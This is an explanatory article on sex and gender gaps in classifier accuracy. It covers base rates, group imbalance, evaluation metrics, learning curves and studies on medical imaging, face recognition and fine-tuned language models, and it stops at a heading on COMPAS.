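# Gender gaps in classifier accuracy under imbalanced training data

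## Base rates, group sizes and how detection is scored

A classifier is a computer program that assigns cases to categories. A binary classifier has only two categories, one for cases with the condition of interest and one for cases without it. Radiologists use binary classifiers to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and researchers have built others to look for signs of poor mental health in mobile-phone data.

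A classifier can be more accurate for one sex than the other. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, describes a classifier that Park and colleagues trained on mobile-phone data in 2022. It was right for 87% of the men and 71% of the women. The sample was small, so the true size of the gap is uncertain.

Gaps like this can arise partly because the training data has fewer examples from one sex, or because the condition is more common in one sex. These two causes are easy to confuse because either can leave the classifier with few examples of, say, women who have the condition. The choice of performance measure also matters, since on the same results one common measure can be higher for women while another is higher for men.

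### How a classifier learns and decides

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, which are past cases where someone has already established the right answer. Each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray image, with a label that marks the case as an event (the condition is present) or a non-event. Many papers call events "positives".

During training the program gives each record a score between 0 and 1, and an optimisation procedure compares the score with the label. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that developers often optimise the log-likelihood when they fit logistic regressions and deep neural networks. The negative log-likelihood is a penalty summed over all records. An event with score p adds −ln(p), and a non-event adds −ln(1 − p). An event that scored 0.6 adds about 0.5, and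 one that scored 0.1 adds about 2.3. The procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the total. Unless the developers decide otherwise, every record has the same weight, so a group with few records or few events has correspondingly little influence on the result.

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the program flags every case that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake, and they illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. A surgeon who uses it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one that treats a cancer. In a test on 894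 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at this threshold caught 414 of the cancers, missed 20, and flagged 164 women whose tumours were benign.

This way of setting a threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of cases that score 10% are events. In the ADNEX test there were 23% more cancers than the scores predicted, so the scores were too low on average for those patients.

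### A dataset with two imbalances

In an invented dataset of 10,000 records, 700 of the 7,000 men and 120 of the 3,000 women have the event. Group size is the number of records for men or for women. The base rate, which medical papers usually call prevalence, is the share of a group's records that are events. Here it is 10% for men and 4% for women.

Women account for 30% of the records but only about 15% of the events (120 of 820). Men have 5.8 times as many events because there are 2.3 times as many men and each man is 2.5 times as likely to have the event. Collecting data on 4,000 more women with the same 4% base rate would make the two groups equal in size, but women would still have only 280 events, compared with 700 for men.

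The different base rates also make calibration harder to judge from the whole dataset. A useless classifier that scored everyone at 8.2% would have perfect calibration overall, since 820 of the 10,000 records are events. Its scores would be too low for men and about double the true rate for women. Van Calster and colleagues mention separate calibration plots for subgroups as one way to check a model's fairness.

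### Equal error rates, unequal precision

Suppose a classifier, at its chosen threshold, flags 60% of the events and 5% of the non-events in both sexes. Four measures describe the outcome.

- Sensitivity is the share of events that the classifier flags. Other names for it are recall and true positive rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-events that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are events. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
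- Accuracy is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that the classifier gets right.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Events | 700 | 120 | 820 |
| Events flagged | 420 | 72 | 492 |
| Events missed | 280 | 48 | 328 |
| False alarms | 315 | 144 | 459 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 57% | 33% | 52% |
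| Accuracy | 91.5% | 93.6% | 92.1% |

The classifier has the same sensitivity (60%) and false positive rate (5%) for men and women, but 57% of flagged men have the condition, compared with 33% of flagged women. The difference comes entirely from the base rates, which are 10% for men and 4% for women. A flag multiplies the odds of having the condition by the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate, here 60/5 = 12. The odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 12:9 for men and from 1:24 to 12:24 for women.

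Accuracy is slightly higher for women, even though precision is much higher for men. The classifier correctly classifies 95% of non-events but only 60% of events, and women have proportionally more non-events. With these error rates, accuracy equals 95% minus 0.35 times the base rate, so it rises as the event becomes rarer. An analyst could therefore conclude that the classifier works better for women or for men, depending on which of the two measures they compared.

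The appropriate measure depends on the question. Van Calster and colleagues consider precision more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity, since a doctor knows whether the program flagged a patient but does not yet know whether the patient has the disease. A woman who faces a biopsy after a flag has good reason to care that only a third of such flags are correct. However, precision is a poor guide to whether a classifier has learned to recognise the condition less well in women, because it changes with the base rate even when the ability to recognise events stays the same. In the ADNEX test, for example, precision was 72% in a group where 49% of the women had cancer. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it would be about 10% in a population with a 4% base rate.

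Accuracy can also mislead when events are rare, because a classifier that flags nobody still scores well. In the invented dataset, such a classifier is 90% accurate for men and 96% accurate for women. The working classifier is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than this for men and 2.4 points less accurate for women, although it finds 72 of the 120 women with the event. Van Calster and colleagues note that the stronger the imbalance between events and non-events, the easier it is to reach high accuracy by putting everyone in the larger category. The accuracy figures that Cho quotes for the mobile-phone classifier, 87% and 71%, are also hard to interpret, because on their own they do not show whether the classifier missed more women with the condition, raised more false alarms among healthy women, or both.

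### Scores across all thresholds

All four measures depend on the threshold, but a developer may want to know how well the scores separate events from non-events before choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The base rate does not affect these reference values, since each comparison uses one event and one non-event.

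AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but a woman at extremely high risk would no longer reach the threshold for advanced surgery. A classifier can therefore have the same AUROC for men and women but detect a different share of events in each group at a shared threshold.

An AUROC for the whole dataset can also hide a problem in the smaller group. The invented dataset has about 7.5 million pairs of one event and one non-event. Both people are men in 59% of these pairs and women in under 5%, and the rest pair a man with a woman. If the classifier ranked women almost at random, the overall AUROC would fall only modestly, so a separate AUROC for each sex is necessary.

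Some researchers advise against AUROC when events are rare, because a classifier can have a high AUROC and low precision. Van Calster and colleagues reply that this does not make AUROC misleading, because it is meant to measure separation, not precision or the consequences of mistakes. The usual alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold and is summarized by the area under it (AUC-PR). Because precision depends on the base rate, a classifier that guesses at random would have an AUC-PR of about 0.10 for the men in the invented dataset and 0.04 for the women.

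### What a recorded sex or gender captures

Any comparison of men and women relies on a dataset column that sorts people into two groups, but datasets often leave it unclear whether that column records sex or gender. Sex usually refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, anatomy and hormone levels, while gender refers to identity and social role. Albert and Delano (2022) explain in *Sex Trouble* that the "sex" field in a health record may contain the sex assigned to the patient at birth, the hospital's billing category, or the patient's own gender identity. They found no machine-learning papers on health records that discussed how staff had gathered this information or what it meant.

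In practice, the sex or gender field in a dataset often holds a legal or administrative category. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Every patient had a legal sex on record, but only 20% had an entry for gender identity or sex assigned at birth. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found similar vagueness in 84 calculators for doctors on the medical website MDCalc that use sex or gender as an input. None offered more than two options, and in 16 the label did not match the options, usually because the label was "gender" and the options were "male" and "female". Most of the studies behind these calculators took this information from health records.

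Speech research has the same problem. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the binary*, reviewed 107 Interspeech papers from 2013 to 2023 on speech and sex or gender. About 74% did not define gender, and 80% did not distinguish it from sex. In some speech datasets, human annotators or software guessed the label from the voice, so the data do not record what speakers report about themselves.

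This vagueness probably has little effect on the size of a measured gap when the groups are large, since the possible meanings of the field coincide for most people. It matters a great deal for transgender, non-binary and intersex people, whose results are merged into one of the two columns. Guessed labels can distort the measurement more directly. If software sorts speakers by pitch, it will tend to put low-voiced women in the men's column, and those may be the women whose speech a classifier handles differently.

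A column with the values "male" and "female" also gives little information about why a gap exists. Cho notes that some differences in sensor data are bodily, such as the higher average pitch of women's voices, and that others are social. A person who moves around less may be withdrawing because of depression or may be caring for children, and the column cannot separate these explanations. Neither group is uniform, either. Albert and Delano observe that women before and after menopause have the same marker in the record but very different oestrogen levels.

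### How often studies report results by sex

Most published evaluations of medical AI do not give separate results for men and women. The most detailed count comes from radiology, where Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested commercial products on patients. They excluded 92 studies of single-sex subjects such as breast and prostate imaging. Of the remaining 453, 366 (81%) recorded how many men and women took part, but only 59 of those 366 (16%) reported how well the product worked for each sex. More recent studies were no more likely to report results by sex, and manufacturer-sponsored studies reported results for demographic subgroups about as often as the others. The search ended in November 2024 and one author carried out the work, so the exact percentages call for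 some caution, but the shortfall is too large for this to change the overall finding.

A product's overall sensitivity does not show its sensitivity for each group, but Walston and colleagues give a formula for how low a group's sensitivity could be. If overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share x of the test set, the group's sensitivity could be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/x, because in the worst case every missed event belongs to that group. For Lunit Insight CXR, a product that reads chest X-rays, they found an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%.

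Walston and colleagues use the group's share of patients for x. For sensitivity, x should be the group's share of events, which can be very different. In the invented dataset, a classifier that caught all 700 events among men and none of the 120 among women would have an overall sensitivity of 85%. The formula gives a minimum sensitivity for women of 51% if x is their 30% share of the records, but the true minimum of zero if x is their 15% share of the events.

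Public documents on authorised medical devices are no more informative. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, and 145 of those studies (29%) had information on sex subgroups. Fewer may have given results by sex, since a study could count just by describing its male and female participants. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the summaries for 73 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (43%) had any data on participants' sex. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues,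 2026) found 34 registered trials of the devices on the FDA's list by December 2025, and five of those trials reported an analysis by sex.

Reviews of other specialties and countries also find little reporting, though they count different things. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 122 of 268 eye-care studies from 2020 to 2023 gave participants' sex and 35 gave their gender. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, eight of the 121 studies reviewed either reported performance by race, ethnicity, sex or socioeconomic status or took steps to reduce bias. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 products approved in Japan gave full demographic information for their standalone tests, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

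Cho reports that regulators clear digital therapeutics, which are software treatments for conditions such as insomnia and depression, without requiring any analysis by sex. Cho proposes that regulators set minimum numbers of each sex for pivotal trials and require action after release when a gap between the sexes exceeds a fixed limit.

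## What happens when one sex supplies fewer examples

Because the training penalty is a sum over records, each sex influences the result in proportion to its numbers. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the loss over a whole population as a weighted average of the losses for each group. For two sexes it is:

average loss = (men's share × men's average loss) + (women's share × women's average loss)

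In the invented dataset, men supply 70% of the examples and women 30%, so training favours any change that lowers men's average loss by 0.01, as long as it raises women's by less than 0.023.

Each sex's share of the training data matters when the best settings for men and women differ. Suppose the classifier has one adjustable number, which controls how strongly some feature raises the score, and the best value is 1 for men and 2 for women. Suppose also that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best value, at the same rate for both sexes. If the training data is 70% men and 30% women, the average loss is lowest at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The extra loss is then 0.3² = 0.09 for men and 0.7² = 0.49 for women. With only 10% women, the setting would be 1.1, and the extra loss would be 0.01 for men and 0.81 for women.

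A more flexible classifier can avoid this compromise. If the input reveals a person's sex, as many X-rays do, the classifier can fit separate patterns for men and women and lower both losses at once, however the two are weighted. But it has to estimate the women's pattern mostly from women's records, and having fewer of them makes the estimate less precise.

### Why events can matter more than people

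The same average can be split further, into people with and without the event.

| | Records | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the event | 700 | 7% |
| Men without it | 6,300 | 63% |
| Women with the event | 120 | 1.2% |
| Women without it | 2,880 | 28.8% |

The 120 women with the event carry only 1.2% of the weight in the training loss. A change to the model that lowered the loss on each of their records by 0.5 would reduce their total loss by 60. If it also raised the loss on each man without the event by 0.01, that would add 63, so the optimisation procedure would not make the change.

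The number of events also limits precision. Suppose a classifier relies on a measurement that is higher, on average, in people with the event, and has to estimate this difference for each sex. The standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is proportional to √(1/events + 1/non-events). In the invented dataset, it is 0.093 standard deviations of the measurement for women and 0.040 for men. Adding 2,880 women without the event would nearly double the number of women but reduce their standard error only to 0.092. Adding 120 women with the event would reduce it to 0.067. When events are rare, the numbers of men and women are therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier can learn about each.

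### Bias, variance and noise

A group's small size is only one possible reason for its high error rate. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. They consider training the same kind of classifier many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and taking a majority vote of the predictions for each person. They then compare this vote with the optimal prediction, the best guess anyone could make from the available inputs.

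- Noise is the error that even the optimal prediction makes, because the inputs lack some relevant information.
- Bias is the error that arises when the majority vote differs from the optimal prediction, for example because the classifier is too simple to fit the group.
- Variance is the error that arises when individual classifiers differ from the majority vote, because each has learned from a different limited sample.

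A group's error is the sum of its bias, variance and noise, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each. For yes-or-no predictions, some terms need a minus sign. If the majority vote of classifiers trained on different samples is wrong about a person, a classifier that disagrees with it is right, so variance reduces the error for that person. Chen and colleagues show that the split also works separately for missed events and false alarms, so it applies to sensitivity as well as accuracy.

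More data mainly reduces variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if men and women differ in noise, no classifier can have a gap of zero on average unless its developers measure additional variables or accept more bias or variance for one group. If the groups differ in bias, the remedy is a more flexible classifier.

Adding records with the same mix of men and women as the old ones does not change the compromise value of 1.3 in the earlier example. Adding only women's records moves the value towards 2, which reduces bias for women and increases it for men. When the classifier is too simple to fit both sexes, collecting data on women alone can therefore narrow a gap partly by making the classifier worse for men.

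### What learning curves can diagnose

Developers cannot observe bias and noise directly, and both are hard to estimate when the input has many variables. A learning curve, which shows how a group's error falls as the training set grows, gives indirect evidence. The developer trains the classifier on random subsets of increasing size, measures the error for each sex on records held back from training, and fits a curve. Chen and colleagues use

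error = α / n^β + δ

where n is the number of training records from the group and α, β and δ are constants estimated for that group. The first term shrinks as n grows and represents variance. The constant δ is the level at which the curve flattens out, and it combines noise with whatever bias remains. If the curves for men and women approach the same level, more data should close the gap. If they flatten out at different levels, it will not.

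Chen and colleagues tested this on 32,561 US census records, with a classifier that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. The classifier did not use sex as an input. It missed 39% of the high-earning men and 45% of the high-earning women, and wrongly flagged 11% of the other men and 3% of the other women as high earners. The gap in miss rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in miss rates and 8 points in false alarm rates. The false alarm gap is already 8 points, so more data would not narrow it.

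Part of the remaining gap may be noise. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the classifier missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables may explain managers' salaries less well for women, in which case finer job categories would help more than extra records. The difference in base rates may also contribute, since high incomes were much more common among men.

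The results were more hopeful for a program that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the analysis suggested that more reviews for the less represented gender could remove the difference. Such forecasts need caution, because at practical sample sizes the curve mostly reflects the part of the error that shrinks as data is added, and the data give little evidence of where the curve will flatten out.

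The formula also ignores what a classifier learns about women from men's records. Rolf and colleagues add a term for this:

error = σ² / (own group's records)^p + τ² / (all records)^q + δ

If σ is zero, accuracy depends only on the total number of records, not on how many come from each sex. If τ is zero, accuracy on each sex depends only on the number of records from that sex. Most real cases probably lie in between, and the experiments below can be read as attempts to find out where.

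The formula also implies that the smaller group's share of the training set should be larger than its share of the population, even if the only aim is the lowest overall error. Each extra record from a group helps less than the one before, so the larger group gains little from its last few thousand records. If the constants are the same for both sexes, p is 1 and women are 30% of the population, the best training set is about 40% women.

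### The chest X-ray experiment

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of the effect of group size. The study used two public collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and 56.5% of the images are of men. The other, CheXpert, has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, 60% of them men. For the NIH images, the task was to detect 14 conditions, including pneumonia, hernia and a collapsed lung.

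Larrazabal and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 neural network on sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female and measured AUROC separately for male and female patients. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the data, each with 48,568 images for the NIH collection and 27,147 for CheXpert. To check that the results did not depend on one network design, they also tested ResNet and Inception-v3.

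The male and female images included the same number of cases of each disease, so the base rates were equal and only group size varied. But the design does not show whether the number of images or the number of disease cases matters more, because removing half of the women also removed half of the women with each disease.

Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. The pattern appeared in both collections and with all three networks. When the training set was split 25 to 75 between the sexes, average performance across the diseases was still significantly lower for the minority sex than with a balanced set. Balanced training did about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone.

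A balanced set has half as many images of women as an all-female set of the same size, yet the network detected disease in women about equally well after training on either. The images of men must have made up for most of the missing images of women. In terms of Rolf and colleagues' formula, both the number of women's records and the total number of records mattered.

The results are probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Larrazabal and colleagues used a test that assumes the results from the 20 splits are independent, but the splits drew on the same pool of images. Their failure to find a difference between balanced and single-sex training also does not prove that there is none. The agreement across two collections and three networks is better evidence for the main finding than the very small p-values.

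### How quickly a few examples help

Two years later, in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) ran a finer-grained version of the experiment on a different task, face identification, which is matching a photo to the right person in a gallery of known people. Their training sets all had 70,000 photos of 3,967 celebrities, and the share of women rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The test set had equal numbers of men and women. The table gives the share of photos that MobileFaceNet, one of their smaller networks, matched correctly.

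| Women's share of training set | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.7% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 93.8% | 91.8% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurs when one sex is absent from the training set. Going from no women to 10% women raised accuracy for women by 3.7 percentage points, and going from 10% to 50% added only 1.6. A larger network, ResNet-152, started lower, and one version of it followed the same pattern, with accuracy for women rising from 74.8% with no women to 81.4% with 10% and 86.3% with 50%. Going from 10% men to none lowered accuracy for men by less, 2.3 points for MobileFaceNet and 5.3 points for the same version of ResNet-152. Accuracy was about equal for the two sexes only when men were around 10% of the training set, so some of the gap came from something other than the number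 of examples.

The experiment also showed that an imbalanced test set can understate the gap. Researchers often split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, which gives both the same imbalance. In face identification, a gallery with few women has few wrong women to confuse with the right one, which makes the test easier for women. When 90% of the people in the training set were men, MobileFaceNet's error rate for women was 2.4 times the rate for men on a balanced test set, but only 1.7 times on a test set that was also 90% male. This effect depends on galleries, so it does not carry over directly to a classifier that looks for a disease.

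### Tasks in which numbers matter less

Later studies on other tasks found smaller effects. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) studied face detection, which means locating faces in a picture without identifying them. One person labelled the apparent sex of the faces in 16,256 images. The researchers trained the YOLOv5 detector on both sexes, on men only and on women only, and kept the number of training images the same in the experiments that left a group out.

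When the training set had no women, the detector found 74.5% of female faces, compared with 76.0% when it had both sexes. Without men, it found 71.1% of male faces, compared with 73.0%. Removing men also raised the figure for women to 78.8%. These changes are small given that a whole sex was removed, and the detector still found women slightly more easily than men when trained only on men. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. The effect is probably small because the features that distinguish a face from its background are much the same in men and women.

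*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (Elleaume, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) found that the sex ratio in a sample of brain scans mattered much less than other properties of the sample. The study used norms, which are statistical models of how large or thick a brain region usually is in healthy people of a given age and sex. A doctor could use them to check whether a patient's hippocampus is unusually small, a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease. These models estimate a range instead of assigning a category, but they can also be trained on few cases from one sex.

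Elleaume and colleagues built norms for 167 brain regions from samples of healthy adults, with ratios of women to men of 1:10, 1:4, 1:1, 4:1 and 10:1. They measured error by comparing each person's score with the score from a model trained on all 692 people. Errors were significantly larger with unequal ratios and tended to be lower for the over-represented sex. But a 10-to-1 ratio raised the error by only 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, while a sample with too many younger people raised it by 1.05. Unequal sex ratios had no significant overall effect on the number of regions that the models marked as abnormal. The results were similar in a second dataset. One plausible reason the sex ratio mattered less is that the average difference between men and women in a region's size is simple enough to estimate from a few dozen people, whereas the effect of age has a more complicated shape.

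### Why the effect varies

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general explanation, that a group's share of the training data matters when the neural network represents the groups differently. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which its last layer uses to make the prediction. If a man and a woman with the same disease have similar representations, what the last layer learns from the man also works for the woman.

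Researchers tested how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and images of handwritten digits. They first trained a network on a random part of each dataset, then continued the training (a step known as fine-tuning) on sets of a fixed size in which the group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. In some cases the share made no difference. The X-ray network, for example, did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. In other cases it mattered a good deal. Accuracy on skin images from one source fell by almost 10% when the fine-tuning data had none from that source.

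The distance between the groups' representations predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Three common explanations did not: that the group was rare in the original training data, that the network did badly on it, or that events and non-events were very unequal in number. Alloula and colleagues measured the distance separately for events and non-events, using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

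They also proved a limit for the case in which only the last layer changes. If the distance is at most ε, a different mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In practice the limit is loose. In the digits experiment, even random groupings had an estimated distance of about 0.08, which would allow accuracy to change by about 17 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that distance correlated with sensitivity to group share across many groups, and that when the researchers reduced the distance during training, the group's share mattered less.

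The most relevant test for sex used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, trained on over a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender had little effect on accuracy, but balancing it by X-ray angle or procedure type added two to three percentage points.

This seems to contradict the chest X-ray experiment of 2020, but the two studies trained their networks differently. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network already trained on everyday photographs and adjusted all of its layers, so a network they trained only on men had been given no chest X-rays of women. Alloula and colleagues mostly adjusted the last layer of models already trained on large collections of X-rays. When they adjusted every layer or trained from scratch on their smaller datasets, a group's share affected the loss up to ten times as strongly. An unequal sex ratio in the fine-tuning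 data may therefore do little harm when a developer starts from a large medical model. An unequal ratio in the data used to train the large model could still matter, but the experiment did not vary it.

### When the task is harder for one sex

Unequal numbers of examples can also interact with differences in how hard each group is to classify. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025), Claucich, Hooker and colleagues studied this with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. The networks in each ensemble had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point and the course of training.

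The researchers began with artificial data in which they could control the share of women and the difficulty of the task. They made the task harder for women by reversing the labels of up to half of the women's training records. When the task was equally hard for both sexes, training on equal numbers of women and men gave the smallest accuracy gap and the best overall accuracy. As the women's labels became less reliable, the best training set contained more women. In one example, where women made up 80% of the training data and 40% of their labels were reversed, a single network was less accurate for men. An ensemble of 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and reduced the gap from 1.9 percentage points to almost nothing.

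The next experiments used real images, again with equal numbers of events and non-events for each sex. The best training mix was 40% men and 60% women for detecting lung opacity in CheXpert, and 80% men and 20% women for recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs. In the blond-hair task, this mix reduced the gap by 3.4 points compared with a balanced set and slightly raised overall accuracy. Ensembles helped both sexes in both tasks. In the X-ray task, they improved accuracy for women so much that the gap vanished with three networks and reversed in larger ensembles.

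In Chen and colleagues' terms, ensembles reduce the variance that comes from the randomness of training. They cannot supply missing information or replace a larger sample, because every network in the ensemble learns from the same records.

The findings about difficulty are less certain for real images than for artificial data. Claucich and colleagues defined the harder group as the one with lower accuracy after balanced training. As they acknowledge, a group could also do worse because its members vary more, and would then need more examples for a different reason. In CheXpert the gap after balanced training was not very significant, so the 40–60 mix is weak evidence against equal numbers. The celebrity result is clearer, although it concerns hair colour in famous people.

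### Fine-tuned language models

Outside controlled experiments, a gap is much harder to attribute to group size. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, examined language models using data from a nonprofit's outreach to 471 homeless clients, with roughly four men for every woman. The models predicted the best housing outcome each client reached by 2021, out of four that ranged from remaining on the street to permanent supportive housing.

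Before fine-tuning on these records, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was right for 23% of clients. Fine-tuning raised this to 70%, but it also raised the average difference between a subgroup's sensitivity and the overall sensitivity, across race and gender, from 0.012 to 0.071. Most of the models had lower sensitivity for women than for men, and the difference was especially large after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues say the likely cause is that the model was trained on more examples of men than of women.

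They did not test this explanation, and some of their other results complicate it. When they gave the fine-tuned model summaries of outreach workers' notes, the average difference fell to 0.021 and accuracy barely changed, even though the ratio of men to women was the same. They also added artificial records of women until there were about 70% as many women as men, and found no consistent improvement. The small difference before fine-tuning is also a poor baseline, because a model that is right less often than random guessing among four outcomes can easily treat men and women alike, for instance by giving most people the same answer.

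The sample is also very small. The test set was 15% of the data, or about 70 people, of whom perhaps 14 were women, spread over four outcomes. One woman's result could therefore change the sensitivity for an outcome by a large amount. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on sets of equal size with different ratios of men to women, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with X-rays, but having fewer than 100 women in the dataset makes this difficult.

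## What happens when events are more common in one sex

A classifier can make different errors for men and women even when it has plenty of examples of both. A person's chance of having the event depends on both what their record shows and how common the event is among similar people, and a well-trained classifier takes both into account. If the event is more common in men, a classifier that can tell men from women gives a man a higher score than a woman with the same symptoms. A classifier that cannot tell them apart gives both the same score, even though the man's risk is higher.

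### How a base rate enters a score

The odds of an event are the probability that a person has it divided by the probability that they do not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, splits the odds into two factors. One is the base rate, written as odds. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a record like this one occurs among events than among non-events. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

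log-odds of the event = evidence + ln(base rate / (1 − base rate))

The evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is positive when the record looks more like an event, negative when it looks more like a non-event, and zero when the record gives no information.

Training pushes a classifier towards this sum. The negative log-likelihood is lowest on average when each score equals the true probability of the event given the input, so a classifier whose input reveals a person's sex lowers it by learning a different second term for each sex. In the invented dataset the base rates are 10% for men and 4% for women, so the second term is ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 for men and ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18 for women. Because of this difference of 0.98, a man's odds are 2.7 times a woman's when the evidence is identical.

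Suppose 10% of men and 4% of women have the event, and the classifier's input is a single measurement, x. In both sexes, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for non-events and 2 for events. The logarithm of the ratio of the event density to the non-event density is then 2x − 2, so a measurement of 1 leaves the odds of an event unchanged and a measurement of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. With a measurement of 2, a man has odds of 7.4 to 9, or a 45% chance of the event, and a woman has odds of 7.4 to 24, or a 24% chance.

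The measurement separates events from non-events equally well in men and women. In each sex, the difference in measurement between a random event and a random non-event has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the event has the higher measurement 92% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.92.

### The same threshold with and without knowledge of sex

Suppose a hospital flags everyone with a score of 30% or more, which corresponds to log-odds of at least −0.85. If the classifier can infer sex, it flags a man when 2x − 2 − 2.20 is at least −0.85, which requires a measurement of at least 1.67. A woman needs a measurement of at least 2.17.

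If the classifier cannot infer sex, it uses the whole dataset's base rate of 8.2% for everyone, so men and women both need a measurement of 1.78.

| | Men, sex inferred | Women, sex inferred | Men, sex not inferred | Women, sex not inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement needed for a flag | 1.67 | 2.17 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Events flagged | 439 of 700 | 52 of 120 | 410 of 700 | 70 of 120 |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 43% | 59% | 59% |
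| False alarms | 296 | 44 | 234 | 107 |
| False positive rate | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Precision | 60% | 54% | 64% | 40% |
| True risk at a score of 30% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 17% |

Inferring sex makes the classifier slightly better overall. It finds 491 events instead of 480, with about 340 false alarms either way. But it finds 29 more events among men and 18 fewer among women.

It is debatable whether the gap in sensitivity (63% versus 43%) is a fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are to be expected when accurate scores are applied to groups with different distributions of risk. In their view, a decision-maker should choose an acceptable level of risk and treat everyone above it alike. The classifier that infers sex allows this, because a score of 30% means a 30% risk for everyone. Equalising the error rates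 would mean flagging some women whose risk is well below that of men who go unflagged. In this example, a measurement that indicates a 30% risk for a man indicates a 14% risk for a woman.

This argument depends on the recorded base rates being correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn of "label bias", which arises when the recorded outcome is an imperfect measure of the outcome that matters. Suppose that doctors had overlooked half of the events among women, at random, so that the true base rate was 8% and the recorded one 4%. A classifier that fitted the records perfectly would give every woman a score equal to half her true risk. A woman with a score of 30% would really have a 60% risk, and the classifier would miss more women because the doctors had overlooked events. The scores would still look well calibrated, since the developers would check them against the same records.

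### COMPAS and women's risk of reoffending

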